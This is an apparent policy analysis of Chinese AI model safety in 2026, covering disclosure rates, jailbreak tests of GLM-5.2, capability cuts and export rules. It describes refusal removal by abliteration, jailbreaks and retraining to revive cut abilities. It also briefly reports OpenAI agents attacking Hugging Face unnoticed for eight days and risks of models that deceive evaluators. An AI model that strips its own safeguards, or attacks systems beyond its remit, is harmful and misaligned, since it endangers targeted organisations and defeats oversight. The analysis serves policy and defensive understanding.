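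The American lead can still affect how many people choose Chinese models. A hospital that needs the most capable agent may buy an American one, and more customers would have reason to if the lead grew. But The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* attributes the popularity of open-weight models to their low cost and the freedom to modify them. Customers who choose a model for those reasons may keep it even if it falls further behind.

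A company may also keep using an old model for years because it works. DeepSeek has released better models since R1-0528, but any agent that still runs on R1-0528 is as easy to hijack as it was in 2025, unless its operator has added protections.

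## How far Chinese developers and the Chinese state restrain dangerous models

A Chinese model capable of serious harm is less dangerous if its developer discovers the capability in time and either removes it or keeps the weights private. Chinese developers did more of this in the autumn of 2026 than before, but outsiders can check very little of it. The government's new rules mainly concern what leaves the country, so they would do little to stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model or the state from using one.

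### What developers publish about their tests

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, it found them for 31 models, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine of those had results available at or before launch. For 813 models SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all. (The other 13 presumably came with something too vague to count.)

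The count included only specific results for named models. It excluded general claims that a model had gone through safety training but included tests for toxic language or privacy, so the number of models with published tests for catastrophic risks is probably well below 31. SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

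In another respect, the 3.6 per cent figure makes Chinese developers look worse than they are. The 857 models average about 95 per company, so most must be minor versions or old systems too weak to be dangerous. If only 80 were strong enough to need such tests, and all 31 disclosures concerned those 80, the rate would be 39 per cent. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable count for American companies, though the leading ones have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

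Chinese companies may test privately too. DeepSeek could hardly sort its models into the tiers of its release policy without testing them. But defenders get no warning from tests whose results stay private.

Of the 31 sets of results, 22 came out after launch. Late results are a particular problem for open-weight models, which the developer can't recall.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses to do

In July 2026, CAISI tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to trick a model into complying. Even with the most effective one, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

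However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten of ExploitBench's exploit-building tasks, which don't mention any hostile purpose. It could send up to 300 messages per task. Its safeguards seem to react to stated bad intentions, which an attacker has no reason to reveal.

It's unclear whether the model should have refused. Security researchers build exploits to show that a flaw needs repair, and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because a closed American model had blocked its legitimate request. Checking customers' identities would help distinguish legitimate users from attackers, but Z.ai can't do this for people who run GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

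GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured whether each model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how useful GLM-5.2's help would be.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, so Z.ai's online service might refuse more requests. Someone who downloads the weights can make the model refuse much less, for instance through abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the difference between the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. Kimi K3's safeguards were no more effective in the joint British and American tests.

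Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. In November 2025 CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, published tests of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that CAICT rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. In one group of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The models are old now, but CAICT documented the problem almost a year before the government proposed its export rules.

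### The cuts of autumn 2026

The best evidence of restraint is that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the attack skills of their autumn models. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg report that these models, including Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, were also better at defence. Alibaba's decision to keep its new flagship's weights private is more than a gesture, because its Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world and withholding the weights probably makes the company somewhat less popular with programmers.

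How much the three companies removed is unknown. Ding and Anderson cite no independent test, and a company could describe a small cut and a large one in the same words. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are public, so government testers could run the same tests on it that they ran on Kimi K3 and compare the results.

Ding and Anderson connect the cuts with a draft export ban that the Commerce Ministry published on 16 October. The timing is a little odd, because the models came out in November and a few weeks is very little time to change what a large model learns. But the ministry said in its published answers to questions about the draft that officials had consulted the main companies beforehand, so the companies may have known what was coming and started early. If so, the draft influenced them before it had any legal force, and they might restore some of the abilities if the final version is milder.

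Z.ai's record is mixed. Before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. But according to Anthropic, it had also tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skill into the same model. These actions could be consistent, since a company may want a model that is very good at finding flaws and also want organisations to fix those flaws before the model's release. They suggest that Z.ai was more worried about how people would use the ability than about creating it.

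A late release is not evidence of caution either, since The Business Times attributes the delay to GLM-5.5 partly to American defences against distillation.

### Whether a removed ability stays removed

Alibaba removed material from the training data, a safeguard that should last longer than training a model to refuse or to forget. A forgotten subject may leave traces that further training can revive. If the model never saw the subject, an attacker has to teach it from scratch, which takes examples, computing power and some skill. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing such material balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no existing method completely eliminates the risk.

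Skill at cyberattacks is also hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. A model that can find and fix a mistake in a program already has much of what it needs to exploit that mistake. The new models probably can't get much better at finding flaws for defenders without also getting better at finding them for intruders. An attacker can supply some of the missing knowledge without retraining, by letting the model read published accounts of attacks while it works.

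Older models limit the benefit further, because they are still available. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the British network attack. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an uncut successor would succeed in five of ten attempts and the cut version in none, but a skilled attacker could retrain the cut version to succeed in three.

| Attacker | Success rate if the developer cuts nothing | Success rate if the developer cuts the ability |
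|---|---|---|
| Can't retrain a model | 50% | 10%, using Kimi K3 |
| Can retrain a model | 50% | 30% |

The cut helps most against people with little skill, but it can't lower their chances below what the older model already gives them. It helps less if a skilled attacker publishes the retrained version, because everyone then has a 30 per cent chance. If another developer releases an equally strong model without the cut, both attackers again have a 50 per cent chance. Keeping the weights closed should give more lasting protection, unless someone steals them.

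### Which Chinese rules are binding

Most of the Chinese documents that discuss catastrophic risk don't oblige a developer to do anything about it.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on AI applications | Binding | Mainly what applications do and how they affect users |
| Export registration of October 2026 | Binding but temporary | Sales and licensing abroad of the technologies in the draft catalogue |
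| Revised export catalogue | Still a draft in mid-November 2026 | Export bans on six AI technologies and licences for 17 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | Risks from AI, including loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's risk framework | Voluntary | Red lines for severe risks, and tests for them |

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers many of the right dangers, including models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators or conceal what they can do. But according to SemiAnalysis, it imposes no mandatory duties that depend on a model's capability, and the binding rules don't require frontier developers to assess such risks or publish the results. A developer could train a model with dangerous abilities and publish its weights without testing for these risks, and would break neither the framework nor the binding rules.

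Chinese researchers do serious work on these risks. Besides drawing up red lines with Concordia AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to develop PACEbench, a hacking test with several connected machines and real defences, which the British cyber ranges lack. None of the seven frontier models tested in the first round, in 2025, got past defences such as web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website, but those models are now well out of date. Chinese developers can use this work to test their models properly if they choose to.

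The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, doesn't force developers to restrain dangerous models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. Some of its members test models, but the association showed few signs of testing models itself.

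A general AI law could change how far the Chinese state restrains dangerous models. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to get explicit power, after the law passes, to suspend development of particular high-risk systems. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a general law is needed. In its 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) gave loss of control of very advanced AI only a medium-to-low priority because, although it would be very severe, it was unlikely soon. Officials have sounded more worried since, and in November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards.

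Beijing can also intervene without such a law. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the authorities secured the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. They could probably block a model's release too, but they would first have to know that the model was dangerous, and nobody is required to run the tests that would show this.

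### The draft export ban

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, exporters have had to register since that date before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, but the bans and licence requirements will take effect only with the final catalogue.

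The proposed bans cover AI for attacking networks, AI that generates and alters malicious code, agents for highly sensitive settings, and models trained on what China classes as core data. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence but would not be banned, presumably because defenders use it too.

Large models would also need a licence. The requirement covers a model's weights, source code and training methods if it meets any one of three conditions:

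- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

In late October no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. If they grow four- or fivefold a year, one should cross it in about a year. Four Chinese models met the second condition, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of danger. Z.ai claims that its new GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two or three trillion. The top-ten condition might cover it anyway, though the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

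The draft's exemptions matter more than its thresholds. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. A company that wanted to publish a restricted model's weights would automatically get a licence almost as soon as it reported the release. The draft also excludes access through an API, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes, so a foreign hacker could still use a restricted model through its developer's service.

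It is much less clear how the ban applies to a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the answer may depend on whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for a sensitive use. If the ban covers only tools built for attack, it will miss models like DeepSeek's, which hackers have used through the ARTEX harness. If it covers any model that is good enough at attacking, developers have a strong reason to remove that ability before they publish the model. The cuts at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot suggest that companies are at least preparing for the stricter reading.

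Officials have applied the registration rule lightly so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to a state television account quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. ChinaTalk points out that because public technology is exempt, companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. The draft could therefore speed up some of the releases it was meant to control.

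The AI part of the ministry's explanation is about cyberattacks and doesn't mention help with biological weapons. A separate ban would cover certain technologies for working with pathogens, but a model that advises on such work could apparently still qualify for an automatic licence.

### What Beijing wants from its models

The Chinese government already controls its AI companies closely in some respects. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentions strict content controls and a licensing system. These controls are mostly not aimed at preventing catastrophes. CAICT itself observed that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. A model can do very well on the Chinese tests and still be good at hacking into hospital systems. But the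 government can make every chatbot avoid a political subject, so it could presumably also require a test for hacking ability if it cared about that as much.

The benefits of open models give China a reason not to restrict them. ChinaTalk argues that publishing weights has earned Chinese companies trust, users around the world and a recognisable brand, though it has cost them some revenue. Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that Chinese leaders put economic growth first, even when they expressed concern about safety. In July 2026 Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might nonetheless decide, as the United States had, that models close to Claude Mythos were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. The automatic licences in the October draft suggest that Beijing had not yet made that decision.

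The draft may also have as much to do with trade as with safety. China has often used the catalogue to protect industries in which it leads. The July 2025 revision added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, according to the introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). The new draft includes 12 solar technologies. The Commerce Ministry says the AI controls are meant to keep attack tools away from "non-state actors or malicious entities" (as quoted in English by The Straits Times). That aim is sensible, but a government that wanted to keep valuable technology at home would write many of the same rules.

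None of these rules limits what China's own armed forces and intelligence services can use. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the draft would bar companies from exporting agents designed for national defence. Companies could still build these agents and sell them to the Chinese army. Charles Li of the Taiwanese company TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees the cyber abilities of its models as strategic assets, which gives it reason to keep them from foreign criminals but not to give them up itself. The ban could therefore make misuse by outsiders harder without limiting Chinese espionage. It also would not prevent an accident inside a Chinese laboratory, because it covers only exports.

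### What the dialogue with Washington has produced

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

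By 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still establishing the incident channel.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together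 to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

The military understanding wouldn't stop anyone from training or releasing a dangerous model, and it may not restrain armies much either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to decide faster than its opponents. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. An officer could technically meet a requirement for human involvement by approving a strike five seconds after a computer suggests it.

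The exchange on testing could do more good, because it might give Chinese developers better tests and a reason to use them. The incident channel could also help, because Beijing may learn through China's reporting rules of an accident that the public never hears about, and could then warn Washington. But a government can only pass on what a developer has noticed, so such a channel would not have helped during the eight days before OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

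Before he left for Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect the day the presidents met.
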